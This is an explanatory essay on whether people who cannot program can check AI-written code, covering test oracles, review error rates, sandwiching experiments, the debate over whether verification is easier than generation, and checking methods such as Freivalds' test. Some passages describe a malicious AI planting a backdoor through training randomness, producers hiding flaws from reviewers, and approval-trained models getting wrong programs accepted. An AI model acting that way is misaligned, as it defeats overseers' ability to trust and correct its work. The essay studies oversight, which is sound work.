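# Can Non-Experts Verify AI-Generated Code They Could Not Write?

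## What it means to check code one could not write

Language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants, can turn a request in ordinary English into a working program. Many people who make such requests cannot program, so they have to decide whether to use code that they can read only in part or not at all. The overseer is whoever makes that decision, usually a person but sometimes a weaker AI model. A non-expert is an overseer who could not have written the program.

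Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is Anthropic's own count, and an AI company is not a typical employer of programmers. Its reviewers are also professional engineers, and even so, human review has become a bottleneck there. Other users lack that training. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent (a system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps). Where Anthropic could infer the user's job, software and data work was the largest group, followed by business and finance, then arts and media, management, and the sciences.

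### Programs, specifications and test oracles

Computer scientists worked on this kind of automation, called program synthesis, long before language models existed. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, in *Program Synthesis* (2017), define it as automatically finding a program that satisfies the user's intent, expressed in some form of specification. A specification states what the program should do. *Natural Language-Guided Programming* (2021) explains that it can be as exact as a formula in logic or as loose as a few examples or an English sentence.

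An exact specification leaves little room for misunderstanding, but few people can write one. Early program synthesis systems relied on automated theorem provers and needed precise specifications. Later ones accepted examples of inputs with their correct outputs, which are easier for users to provide but specify less of the program's behavior. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025) describes stating what the program should do as often the hardest part of the process, even for people who know the subject well.

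Many different programs may satisfy the same request, especially when it comes from an end user, as Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*. A system can therefore propose several programs and rank them by how likely each is to be the intended one. Desai, Karkare and colleagues (2015), in *Program Synthesis using Natural Language*, built synthesizers of this sort for narrow jobs such as text editing and flight queries. Across more than 1,200 English descriptions, the intended program ranked first 80% of the time and in the top three 90% of the time. Someone still has to notice when the top-ranked program is wrong.

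To notice wrong outputs, the overseer needs a source for the correct output for a given input. Software testers call this source a test oracle. It may be a set of tests that an engineer wrote earlier, or a person who works out the answer by hand. Working by hand is feasible for a sum over ten spreadsheet rows but not over ten million.

Professional programmers rely heavily on unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with an expected value. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these suit non-technical users poorly. They add that when an AI system writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, because the user must also check whether they match what was intended. Non-experts also cannot judge a program by whether they like it, because that does not show whether it works. *How Beginning Programmers and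 Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) contrasts code with generated pictures and music, where people with no training can quickly tell whether they like the result.

### The cat-and-dog query

The running example is the request "Find the first name of students who have both cat and dog pets." It comes from *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022), in which non-programmers chose between programs by looking at their outputs. The programs are queries in SQL, the standard language for retrieving information from databases.

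A correct query finds the students who own a cat and the students who own a dog, keeps the students who appear in both groups, and returns their first names. A tempting wrong query takes the first names too early. It lists the first names of dog owners, lists the first names of cat owners, and returns every name that appears on both lists. Suppose the database holds three students:

| Student | Pets |
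|---|---|
| Alice Jones | dog |
| Alice Smith | cat |
| Ben Lee | cat and dog |

The correct query returns only Ben, while the wrong one also returns Alice, although no Alice owns both animals. The two queries disagree only when a dog owner and a cat owner share a first name and no student of that name owns both pets, so the wrong query gives correct answers in a class where every first name is different. The fault is therefore a silent defect, meaning that it produces no error message and passes the checks at hand. Zhong and colleagues think even experts would find it hard to tell the two queries apart by eye.

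In this example, anyone who understands the English sentence can serve as the test oracle, judging whether the output for a table of three students is correct. For most software, understanding the request is not enough to do this.

### Who checks, and what the checking involves

Researchers have tested quite different groups of people as overseers, and a result about one group may not hold for another.

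An untrained crowd worker is someone researchers hire through an online platform for short tasks. Such a worker brings literacy, common sense and arithmetic, which is enough for the three students above but would not be enough for a query about hospital billing codes. A non-programmer with domain knowledge knows the field the program serves. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce, and who catches the unusual case it mishandles at the month-end close. Anthropic classifies this accountant as an expert at the task. Under the definition above, the accountant is a non-expert because they could not write the script.

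A weak programmer can write some code but could not have written the program in question. A student who has finished a first programming course is a reasonable example. Such a student could follow the cat-and-dog query line by line and still accept the step where the names replace the students. In practice, the line between weak programmers and non-programmers is blurry. Zhong and colleagues recruited university students who had no computer science degree, were not pursuing one, and had never used SQL, but these criteria do not exclude someone who has written a little Python.

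Researchers use the weaker AI model as a stand-in for a person, mostly because it is cheap and can judge the same program many times. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had models from earlier or smaller tiers review the patches (changes to existing code) that stronger coding agents submitted. They note that "weak" refers to the tier and does not measure ability. Even a small language model has usually seen a great deal of code, so it can follow a Python function that the accountant cannot, though it may know far less about the accountant's firm. So results from model reviewers are only limited evidence about how well people can check code.

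The overseer's job varies as well:

- **Choosing between programs.** The overseer sees two or more candidates, or their outputs, and picks one. The candidates help here, because any input on which they disagree is a clue. With two candidates of which one is right, a coin toss succeeds half the time.
- **Accepting or rejecting one program.** With no rival for comparison, the overseer has to think of the revealing input alone. Someone shown only the wrong query might never think of two students called Alice.
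- **Finding the fault.** The overseer has to say where the program goes wrong, here at the point where it compares first names in place of students.
- **Repairing it.** The overseer has to produce a version that works, which comes close to writing the program.

A person can succeed at one of these and fail at the next. An overseer who knows no SQL can see that Alice should not be in the answer, but still not know which line to change. Coding assistants make this difference matter somewhat less, since the overseer can point out that neither Alice owns both pets and let the model attempt the repair. But the model then returns a new program, which the overseer must again accept or reject.

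### Measuring how well someone checks

An overseer who accepts or rejects programs can make two kinds of mistake, so describing the overseer's performance takes two numbers. The catch rate is the share of wrong programs the overseer rejects, and the over-rejection rate is the share of correct programs the overseer rejects.

Suppose an overseer with a catch rate of 70% and an over-rejection rate of 20% checks 100 programs, of which 60 are correct and 40 are wrong. The overseer accepts 48 of the correct programs and rejects 12. The overseer also accepts 12 of the wrong programs and rejects 28. So 48 of the 60 accepted programs, or 80%, are correct, compared with 60% if there had been no check.

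The catch rate looks like the number that matters, and alone it is close to worthless. An overseer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. So does a locked door. The table compares the overseer above with three who never look at the code:

| Overseer | Catch rate | Over-rejection rate | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
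| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Worked case | 70% | 20% | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| Rejects 70% at random | 70% | 70% | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | none accepted |

The random overseer catches as many wrong programs as the careful one, but also rejects 42 of the 60 good ones. Checking makes an accepted program more likely to be correct only if the catch rate is higher than the over-rejection rate. It multiplies the odds that a program is correct by (1 − over-rejection rate) / (1 − catch rate). For the careful overseer, this is 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, which turns odds of 60 to 40 into odds of 4 to 1. When the two rates are equal, the multiplier is 1, and an accepted program is no more likely to be correct than an unchecked one.

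In practice, a reviewer can catch most defects by rejecting nearly everything. In the study by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4.1 reviewed one set of 32 patches with an organised but unchecked summary of the evidence. It caught 91% of the defective patches but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones (18 of 21). Reviewers in the study could answer "uncertain", which counted as neither a catch nor an over-rejection. That is sensible, but it means that a reviewer who seldom decides anything can have a low over-rejection rate.

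Overall accuracy, the share of all judgments that are right, can be lower for a careful overseer than for someone who accepts everything. Wang and colleagues define verifiability as the expected agreement between the human's judgment and the true answer, with accuracy as one way to score it. The overseer in the worked case judges 76 of the 100 programs correctly (48 accepted and 28 rejected), against 60 for someone who accepts everything. If the AI improves so that 95 of the 100 programs are correct, accepting everything scores 95%, while the overseer, with the same two rates as before, scores about 80%. Yet 98% of the programs the overseer accepts are correct, compared with 95% when everything is accepted. Whether that improvement is worth rejecting 19 good programs depends on how much harm a faulty program would do. It probably isn't worth it for a list of pet owners, but it may well be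 for a payroll system.

A third measure, the checking advantage, is how much more often a person judges programs for a task correctly than they could write a correct one. If the overseer in the worked case could have written 10 of the 100 programs, the checking advantage is 76 minus 10, or 66 percentage points. The same person would have had an advantage of 50 points by accepting every program without looking at it, so only 16 of the 66 points come from looking at the programs. A large checking advantage shows that checking is easier than writing only if the overseer also beats the best score possible without looking.

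### Sandwiching

To measure any of these rates, somebody must know which programs are correct. In an experiment, this can be an expert whom the overseer is not allowed to consult. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design, which she called sandwiching, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The AI model is more capable at some task than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get expert-quality results from the model using the methods being tested, and researchers compare their results with the experts' to see how close they came. In Cotra's first example, engineers train a model to write short functions, and then people who do not know how to code try to match the engineers' results.

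In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into a procedure and tried a simplified version of it. Non-experts work with the model until they believe their answers are reliable, and experts score those answers only at the end. Keeping the experts out until then is meant to imitate a future in which no expert can check the AI's work. The procedure allows any method of assistance, including debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, and amplification, in which a person puts smaller questions to AI assistants and combines the answers.

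Participants in their trial answered multiple-choice exam questions, and their only help was a chat with an unreliable model. They answered 57% of the questions correctly alone and 75% with the model, while the model alone answered at most 66% correctly. An earlier published estimate put experts at about 90%, so the chat closed a little over half of the gap between unaided participants and experts. The conditions were generous, because participants saw the right answer after each question and the researchers left out one of the five participants, who had scored 84% without help. More worrying for anyone who hopes to rely on such overseers, 19% of the answers were wrong even when the group's combined vote carried the highest possible confidence.

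None of that work involved code. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to "vibe coding", in which a user describes software in everyday language and the AI builds it. The paper compares expert supervision with supervision by non-experts, who can neither fully specify the software they want nor reliably verify it. It evaluates the requirements document that the model writes before any software is built, so a good score would still leave the finished program unchecked.

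It is also not obvious who the expert should be. A reader's comment on Cotra's post compares the problem to that of a business owner who needs a contract from a lawyer. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, so the proper standard is the contract that an owner trained in law would have written. The accountant's script raises the same difficulty. A software engineer who knows nothing about reconciliation could approve a script that the accountant would rightly reject. An experiment that used the engineer as its expert would then count the accountant's rejection as an over-rejection.

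## The view that checking a program is easier than writing it

Several AI researchers hold that checking work is easier than producing it in nearly every field, and computer scientists have proved results of this kind for particular problems. If the same is true of programs, someone who cannot write a program may still be able to decide whether to accept it. But non-experts need checking to take less knowledge, and it may be easier only because it takes less computation.

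### The case from ordinary experience

Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) makes the longest case for this view. Leike worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He planned for AI systems to produce most alignment research and for people to evaluate it with AI assistance. The plan depends on evaluation being easier than generation, which he calls "a very general property that holds across many domains." In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, he says, a little more cautiously, that this is true "for a lot of tasks that we care about."

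Leike's examples come mostly from outside computing. A sport is only worth watching if spectators can tell who is winning, and competing in it is only worthwhile if most of them could not play nearly as well. Shoppers compare smartphones they could never build. Employers spend far less time judging an employee's work than the employee spends doing it, and he argues that if they learned nothing from these judgments, promotions and firings would be close to random.

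He also cites NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, yet separate committees reach the same accept-or-reject decision 77% of the time. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of its submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree on 62.5% of them. The reviewers are also researchers in the field, so the example shows that checking saves time for experts. The sports fan and the phone buyer are better evidence about non-experts, because they judge things they could not do or make.

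Leike gives nutritional supplements as an example of a product that buyers cannot judge. Testing one takes expensive laboratory equipment, so most people can only take it and see how they feel, and the market is full of poor supplements. Someone who cannot program and receives a payroll script may be more like the supplement buyer than the phone buyer, because the script can run smoothly and still pay people the wrong amount.

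Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, states the premise more strongly. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who, as Christiano reads him, argues that people could not verify the most important work AI systems might propose. Christiano thinks this is probably wrong, because in research and development verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain." He presents this as practical experience, in a list he says is mostly stated without argument. The people who verify research and development usually have training in it, so his evidence has the same limit as the NeurIPS figures.

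A commenter on John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which disputes that checking is easier, points out that "verification is easier than generation" and "verification is easy" are different claims. If writing a payroll system took ten years of training and checking one took five, checking would be easier, but an accountant without those five years of training still couldn't do it.

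In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Jason Wei argues that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve, some are about equally hard, and some are harder to verify. For example, proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. His programming examples fall into the first two groups. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but any layperson can quickly verify that it works. For some data-processing programs, following and verifying another person's code takes as long as writing one's own.

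The difference is probably whether the user can see the fault. A photo that fails to load is obvious on the screen, but a column of wrong totals looks much like a column of right ones. Even with the website, a layperson cannot check everything by using it, such as how it stores passwords.

Wei adds that preparation can make verification easier. Reading code for mistakes is tedious, but anyone with a good set of test cases can check a solution in seconds, as the programming-exercise site LeetCode does. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Tasks are best for training when everyone agrees on what counts as a good solution, and when solutions can be checked in seconds, many at a time and with little error, and ranked from better to worse. A computer running tests is well suited to such checking. If Wei is right, users will receive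 fewer programs with errors that tests can catch, but they will not get better at spotting the errors that remain.

### Problems whose answers are quick to check

Leike's first example is NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Sudoku, which Wei also uses, is one such problem. Checking a completed 9-by-9 grid means confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. On a larger grid with n cells to a side, the check looks at each of the n² cells three times, so doubling the side only quadruples the work.

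Nobody knows a method for solving the puzzle that stays fast on every grid as the grids grow, and the number of steps needed to try possible fillings grows exponentially. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for the hardest problems in NP, though nobody has proved it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) illustrates the gap between finding and checking an answer with the task of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. Checking an answer takes a split second, but finding it is practically impossible, and internet security relies on that difference.

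These results cover only problems that have a quick check. As another comment under Wentworth's post notes, verification is easier than generation among problems for which verification is easy. Results about NP therefore cannot show whether a particular programming request has a quick check.

Unlike a completed sudoku grid, a program also has to work on every input it may receive. A checker can prove a program wrong with one input, as the two students called Alice do for the cat-and-dog query, but cannot prove it right that way.

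### Checking each output

One way around this difficulty is to check the program's output each time it runs, rather than the program itself. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed this approach, called program checking, in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Deavours, in a technical report, defines a program checker as verifying that the output for a particular input is correct. It gives no assurance about other inputs, but it can run again for each new one.

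Sorting is a simple example. Suppose a program receives the list 3, 1, 2 and returns 1, 2, 2. One pass through the output confirms that it is in order, but the 3 has disappeared and there is an extra 2. The checker must also confirm that both lists contain the same items, with the same number of copies of each. UC Davis' *Lecture 11*, from a computer science course, describes a way to do this by turning each list into a polynomial:

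- Input: P(x) = (x − 3)(x − 1)(x − 2)
- Output: Q(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 2)

If the lists contain the same items, P and Q are equal at every x. If they do not, P and Q can be equal at no more than N − 1 values of x, where N is the number of items in each list. The checker therefore picks x at random from a large set and compares P and Q at that value. At x = 5, P is 24 and Q is 36, which exposes the fault. Here P and Q are equal only at x = 1 and x = 2, so a random choice from the whole numbers 1 to 1,000 has a 2 in 1,000 chance of missing the fault.

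This check runs in linear time, meaning twice as many items take about twice as many steps. (In practice, the checker works with remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the products small.) Sorting by comparing items takes on the order of N log N steps, so the check saves a modest amount of work. For a million items, sorting takes about 20 million comparisons, while the check takes one million comparisons and two million multiplications.

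It is much larger for matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices A and B by the school method takes n³ multiplications. If a program claims that the product is C, a checker can use Freivalds' test, named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds:

1. Toss a coin n times to make a column r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
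3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two answers differ.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes n² multiplications, so one round takes 3n². A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, the true product minus C is a matrix D with a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The two answers in step 4 differ by D times r. If every coin toss except toss j is held fixed, changing toss j from 0 to 1 changes entry i of that difference by a nonzero amount, so the entry cannot be zero both times. At least one of the two values of toss j therefore exposes the error, so the chance of missing it is at most 1/2.

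In a 2-by-2 example, the true product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), and the program returns (4, 4) and (10, 9). If r is (0, 1), the test compares (4, 8) with (4, 9) and rejects the program's answer. If r is (1, 0), both sides give (4, 10) and the test misses the error. Ten rounds with fresh coin tosses have at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing an error. For n = 1,000, they take 30 million multiplications, against a billion for the full product. UC Davis gives a more general version in which the entries of r come from a larger set of numbers, and the chance of missing an error is at most 1 divided by the size of that set.

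After ten rounds, the test catches over 99.9% of wrong products and never rejects a correct one. Human overseers are unlikely to come close to these rates.

### Proof-carrying code

Checking outputs one at a time doesn't help when a single bad run would do the damage, for example by corrupting the computer's memory. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code for such cases. Guo and colleagues place it in a line of work that follows the rule "do not trust the producer; check its evidence."

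The recipient of the code sets a rule, such as that the program must never read memory outside the region assigned to it. The producer writes the program and supplies a formal proof that it obeys the rule. A small program on the recipient's side then checks that each step of the proof follows and that the proof concerns this exact code. This check is mechanical, even though finding the proof may take great ingenuity. The recipient has to trust the proof checker and the machinery around it, but not the producer. Leike imagines an AI system that proves theorems and supplies its proofs in the same way, so that people could use its results without trusting it.

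A proof like this shows only that the program follows the rule. The wrong cat-and-dog query could come with a valid proof that it never touches forbidden memory and still return Alice. *Formal Verification, Casually Explained* (2018) makes the general point that correctness only has meaning relative to a specification. A program that gives 1 × 1 as 2 is correct if that is what its owner wants.

### Less computation and less knowledge

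In all of these examples, checking takes less work than solving, but it does not always take less knowledge. A person checking a sudoku uses the same rules as the person solving it. A computer that cannot factor a 2,000-digit number in practice could still do it by trying every possible divisor, given enough time. But someone who cannot program might not understand a line of SQL no matter how much time they had.

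Applied to people, the argument is that someone can know the right answer for a small case without knowing how to compute it in general, as with the cat-and-dog query and its table of three students. Similarly, a child who has never heard of a sorting algorithm can see that 1, 2, 2 is the wrong way to sort 3, 1, 2. A program that gets a small case wrong is incorrect, even if it gives the right answer for ten thousand students.

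Checking a program with less knowledge sometimes takes more computation. Someone who doesn't know SQL can check a query's result by going through ten thousand student records by hand, but this is far more work than running the query. Checking small cases avoids most of that work, but only if someone finds a case where the right program and the wrong one give different results.

| What someone checks | What the checker avoids | What the checker still has to know |
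|---|---|---|
| A completed sudoku | Searching for the solution | The rules of sudoku |
| A matrix product, with Freivalds' test | Most of the multiplications | How to multiply a matrix by a column, and why a match is evidence |
| Proof-carrying code | Finding the proof | Whether the rule covers what matters |
| The cat-and-dog query on three students | Learning SQL | What the request means |

An expert can also build the knowledge into a tool. Someone who understands Freivalds' test writes it once, and then anyone can see whether a matrix product passed. Wei's test cases work the same way. This is probably the easiest way for non-experts to check code, but it requires an expert to have already written the tool. Experts have probably done so for sorting and matrix multiplication, which millions of people need, but probably not for a script that reconciles one firm's accounts.

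The mathematical arguments also depend on a precise specification. Sorting can be specified precisely in one sentence, but a request to "flag the unusual invoices" is vague enough that two sensible people could disagree about whether a given output satisfies it.

They also assume an easy test, which for code usually means running it. Leike asks whether evaluating code is still easier than writing it when the overseer is not allowed to run it. Running a program is itself dangerous if an AI system might have hidden something harmful in it. He suggests that rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding the hidden flaw. He cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behavior.

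Finally, the checker has to know what to test for. Leike gives the example of a malicious AI system that writes code for training another model. The system can plant a backdoor, a hidden way to make the model misbehave, by controlling only the random numbers used in training. An evaluator who does not know that this is possible will miss the flaw, even with access to all the code.

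## The view that checking a program takes the knowledge needed to write it

On the view opposed to Leike's and Christiano's, most of the difficulty of programming is in working out which questions to ask, rather than in typing the code. If so, a person who could not have written a program lacks most of what they need to check it. For example, someone writing a payroll script has to decide how it should treat an employee who leaves in the middle of the month, and someone checking the script has to think of the same case and know the rule that applies.

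John Wentworth defends this view and disputes Christiano's premise that checking solutions is generally easy. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that this premise accounts for most of their disagreement about AI. He reasons that if it were true, people could safely delegate almost anything, and his own conclusions would look much like Christiano's.

### Wentworth's counterexample

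Wentworth argues that checking a program is not always easier than writing one, starting with programs that halt, meaning that they eventually finish. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since a single line that prints "hello" will do, but checking whether someone else's program halts can be extremely hard. For example, a program of only a few lines can go through the even numbers from 4 upward and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Working out whether it ever stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to resolve for centuries. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it halts.

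Commenters replied that nobody has to accept such a program. One compared the situation to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Confirming that a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough would take a very precise instrument, but the customer can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a reviewer who cannot tell whether a program halts can ask for one without loops or functions that call themselves. The reviewer can also ask for a proof, and reject the program if the proof is too hard to follow.

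Sending back every program one can't follow works for a reviewer who finds some programs clear and others obscure. An accountant who has never used Python can't follow any Python script, so they would reject them all, including the correct ones.

Wentworth answers that the producer may be looking for programs that fool the reviewer. He thinks secure software is easier to write than to verify, because the verifier has to rule out every possible attack. He also thinks reviewing seems easy mainly because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. He says almost nobody would feel competent to review a scientific paper if missing a problem carried a death sentence. A critic replied that by that standard nobody would be competent to write one either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a fault.

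The same critic asked for an example of a software flaw that is hard to recognize even after someone points it out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws if they existed, so the lack of known examples is very weak evidence against them. The critic then mentioned a contest in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking C code. After looking at some of the entries, he thought laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Another commenter objected that confirming one flaw is much easier than confirming that none are left. This objection probably matters more for an overseer, because accepting a program means believing that no serious flaw remains.

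Researchers have found that training AI systems for human approval can raise the rate at which human evaluators accept wrong programs.

### Knowing the right output

A person can run a program without understanding its code, but the result only helps them check the program if they know what it should have been. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the test oracle problem as the challenge of telling correct from incorrect behavior for a given input. Researchers have worked for decades on generating test inputs automatically, but Barr and colleagues point out that none of these advances solves the problem. For example, a tool can generate a million payroll records to test a program, but someone still has to know what each employee should be paid.

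They describe an oracle as sound if it accepts only correct behavior and complete if it accepts all correct behavior. A sound oracle therefore has a catch rate of 100%, and a complete one has an over-rejection rate of zero. In general, no oracle can be both. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* similarly treats oracles as useful rules of thumb that sometimes lead to the wrong decision. If no oracle is always right, it is hard to write a test that a junior tester can run and judge correctly. The article gives this as one reason skilled testing is not routine work.

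Some faults take very little knowledge to spot. A program that crashes is nearly always wrong, and Barr and colleagues note that detecting a crash takes neither domain knowledge nor a formal specification. They call this kind of check an implicit oracle. In one study they cite, 60% of web applications showed anomalies and execution failures. A layperson who only watches for breakdowns may therefore catch quite a lot, but won't catch a payroll script that runs smoothly and applies last year's tax rate.

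An overseer can also find a fault without knowing the right output, by checking a relation that should hold between two outputs, which testers call metamorphic testing. In the cat-and-dog example, changing a student's first name should not change how many students the query finds. The wrong query returns two names, Alice and Ben, for the table of three students. If the overseer renames Alice Smith, the cat owner, to Carol, the same query returns only Ben. This exposes the fault even if the overseer never worked out which students own both animals. But someone has to think of the relation, and many wrong programs satisfy it. For example, a payroll script with the wrong tax rate still gives the same totals when the employees' names change.

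When nobody has a specification or an automatic oracle, a person has to judge each output. That person may draw on what Barr and colleagues call "informal specifications, expectations, norms and domain specific information." Often they need to know about payroll or medicine, and an accountant may know more about payroll than a professional programmer does. So the oracle problem is a reason to think that checking takes knowledge, but often not knowledge of how to write code.

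The readability of the test inputs also matters. Automatically generated inputs are often strings of nonsense characters, and people take longer to judge what a program should do with them. In a set of case studies that Barr and colleagues describe, people judged tests faster and more accurately when the strings resembled real words. An overseer who fails on unreadable test data might therefore succeed on readable data, such as a table of three named students.

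### Working on every input

Even an overseer who knows every right answer can rarely try every input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need almost 600 years. Testing only some inputs can miss mistakes. For example, a program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year is correct from 1901 to 2099 but wrong for 1900 and 2100, so someone could test 199 years in a row without finding a mistake.

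Testing can still show that failures are uncommon. A program that fails on 0.3% of ordinary inputs has only about a 5% chance of getting 1,000 randomly chosen ones right, so 1,000 correct outputs are fairly good evidence that the failure rate is lower than that. This is often enough, but the tester needs to know the 1,000 right answers, and the inputs have to resemble those the program will receive in use. Such testing also gives little protection against a rare failure that does enormous damage.

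Reading the code could in principle cover all inputs at once. The usual objection comes from Rice's theorem. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

The theorem follows from Turing's result about halting. Imagine a perfect checker that can tell whether any program answers the cat-and-dog request correctly. Given any other program P, write a new program that does two things:

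1. Run P and throw away its result.
2. Run the correct cat-and-dog query and return its answer.

If P halts, the new program always returns the right answer. If P runs forever, the new program never reaches the second step and returns nothing. Running the perfect checker on the new program would therefore determine whether P halts. Since no procedure can do this for every P, the perfect checker cannot exist. Similar constructions work for the other properties the theorem covers.

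None of this stops anyone from checking a particular program. The theorem rules out an algorithm that is always right about all programs, but it allows one that is right about most and answers "don't know" for the rest. It also does not make the short cat-and-dog query hard to understand. Programmers tend to write code that people can reason about, partly because they have to maintain it.

The theorem also cannot show that experts check programs better than non-experts, because it limits the best programmer in the world as much as it limits the accountant. Writers have an advantage over checkers because they can stay with methods they understand, while a checker has to deal with whatever methods the code uses. One commenter on Wentworth's views gave this as a reason why writing code yourself can be easier than validating someone else's.

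Wentworth's more practical objection is that stating what a program should do in a formal language usually takes at least as much work as writing the program. If he outsourced part of an app and a contractor sent back a large piece of C code, formal verification tools could in principle prove that the code does what he wants, but only once he had a formal specification of what that is. Proofs about code therefore help non-experts most when somebody else has already written the specification.

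### Work that is missing

A missing case is harder to find than a wrong line of code, because the checker has to think of the case before they can notice that the program omits it. If the payroll script had no rule for employees who leave mid-month, someone who read and understood every line would still find nothing incorrect.

Spreadsheet formulas are small programs, and research on them gives some idea of how common such omissions are. In one experiment reviewed in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016), 31% of the errors that people made while building a spreadsheet were omissions. In another it was 53%, though Panko attributes the high figure to the wording of the task. Participants read that crews of two would build each wall in three eight-hour days, and many left out one of the numbers. The correct labor per wall is 2 × 3 × 8, or 48 hours. Someone who forgets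 that a crew has two people gets 24, and neither the formula nor the answer looks odd.

Panko reports that checkers tend to find very few omissions, especially when the error comes from misunderstanding the situation. A checker who shares the builder's misunderstanding has no reason to notice that something is missing. In an experiment by Brown and Gould, 44% of the spreadsheets had errors other than omissions, and the figure rose to 63% when omissions were included.

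Noticing what a program leaves out also depends mostly on knowing the task. Someone who has run a payroll for ten years will probably think of the employee who leaves mid-month, while a programmer new to payroll may not. But noticing that a program doesn't handle a lost network connection depends on knowing how software fails.

### Faults that ordinary use does not show

Some properties of a program have no visible effect in normal use. A website that stores passwords as readable text looks the same on the screen as one that scrambles them first. The difference shows when someone steals the database, because the thief can read the unscrambled passwords.

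Reliability raises the same problem. A ticket website may work perfectly for one person testing it but sell the same seat twice when two customers buy at the same moment. Barr and colleagues mention servers that stop responding when many requests arrive together, and programs with memory leaks, which fail to release memory they no longer need. A user who tries a program for ten minutes is unlikely to see either fault.

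The view is strongest for things like password storage, because checking them requires knowledge of software. The accountant's understanding of reconciliation doesn't help, and neither does watching the program run. To check these things, the accountant has to know that they can go wrong.

Some of this knowledge is built into tools. Fuzzing, for example, feeds a program large numbers of random inputs and reports the ones that make it crash or misbehave. Barr and colleagues describe it as a common way to find security vulnerabilities. The person running a fuzzer doesn't need to know the correct output for any input, but does need to know that the tool exists and what it misses. A fuzzer that looks for crashes would not detect that a program stores passwords in readable form, since storing them that way causes no crash.

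Wentworth thinks that most products have flaws of this kind. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* gives the example of ordinary goods in his house, such as a refrigerator or a keyboard, which may be bad in ways the buyer never thought to check. Buyers can easily get other people to make things with the properties they can verify, but he expects the other properties to suffer. The commenter who distinguished "verification is easier than generation" from "verification is easy" replied that Wentworth would have to argue that people could build a better refrigerator from scratch more easily than they could notice the flaws in the one he has.

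The commenter is right about the comparison, but it sets a low standard for non-experts. They could not have written the program at all, so checking it is easier for them than writing it, even if they catch only one flaw in ten.

### Checking by eye

End-user programmers, including many accountants and scientists, write programs to get some other job done. They have long had to judge code with little training in testing, and they mostly run the program and look at the output.

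For *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, O'Brien (2025) surveyed 199 researchers at the University of Michigan who had used language models for programming, and interviewed 14 of them. Eleven of the 14 said they ran the generated code and inspected its output. Only two described explicit testing. One, an engineering professor with 50 years of experience, said of any code, including his own, "I assume it's wrong and I test it." Most of the 14 were confident that they could tell whether generated code was correct, but records of their conversations with the models showed several cases where the code did something unintended that could have affected scientific results.

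These scientists could program, and the median survey respondent had done so for six years. They often worked in languages they did not know well, so they were more like weak programmers than people who have never written code. Some also relied on the model's own explanation of its code without checking it against another source.

Looking at the output sometimes works. O'Brien cites a study by Gu and colleagues in which data analysts caught faults by glancing at features such as a table's size and column names. She also cites a study by Ragavan and colleagues in which participants used ordinary English to do calculations in a spreadsheet. One participant accepted a table of summary statistics because it had the right shape, although its numbers were wrong. A glance is probably enough to catch a fault that changes a table's shape, but not one that changes only its contents.

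Spreadsheet research found the same confidence long before language models. In Brown and Gould's experiment, nine people built 27 spreadsheets, and each person made at least one error. On average, they rated themselves "quite confident" of their accuracy, but this was four on a five-point scale, so they may have had some doubts.

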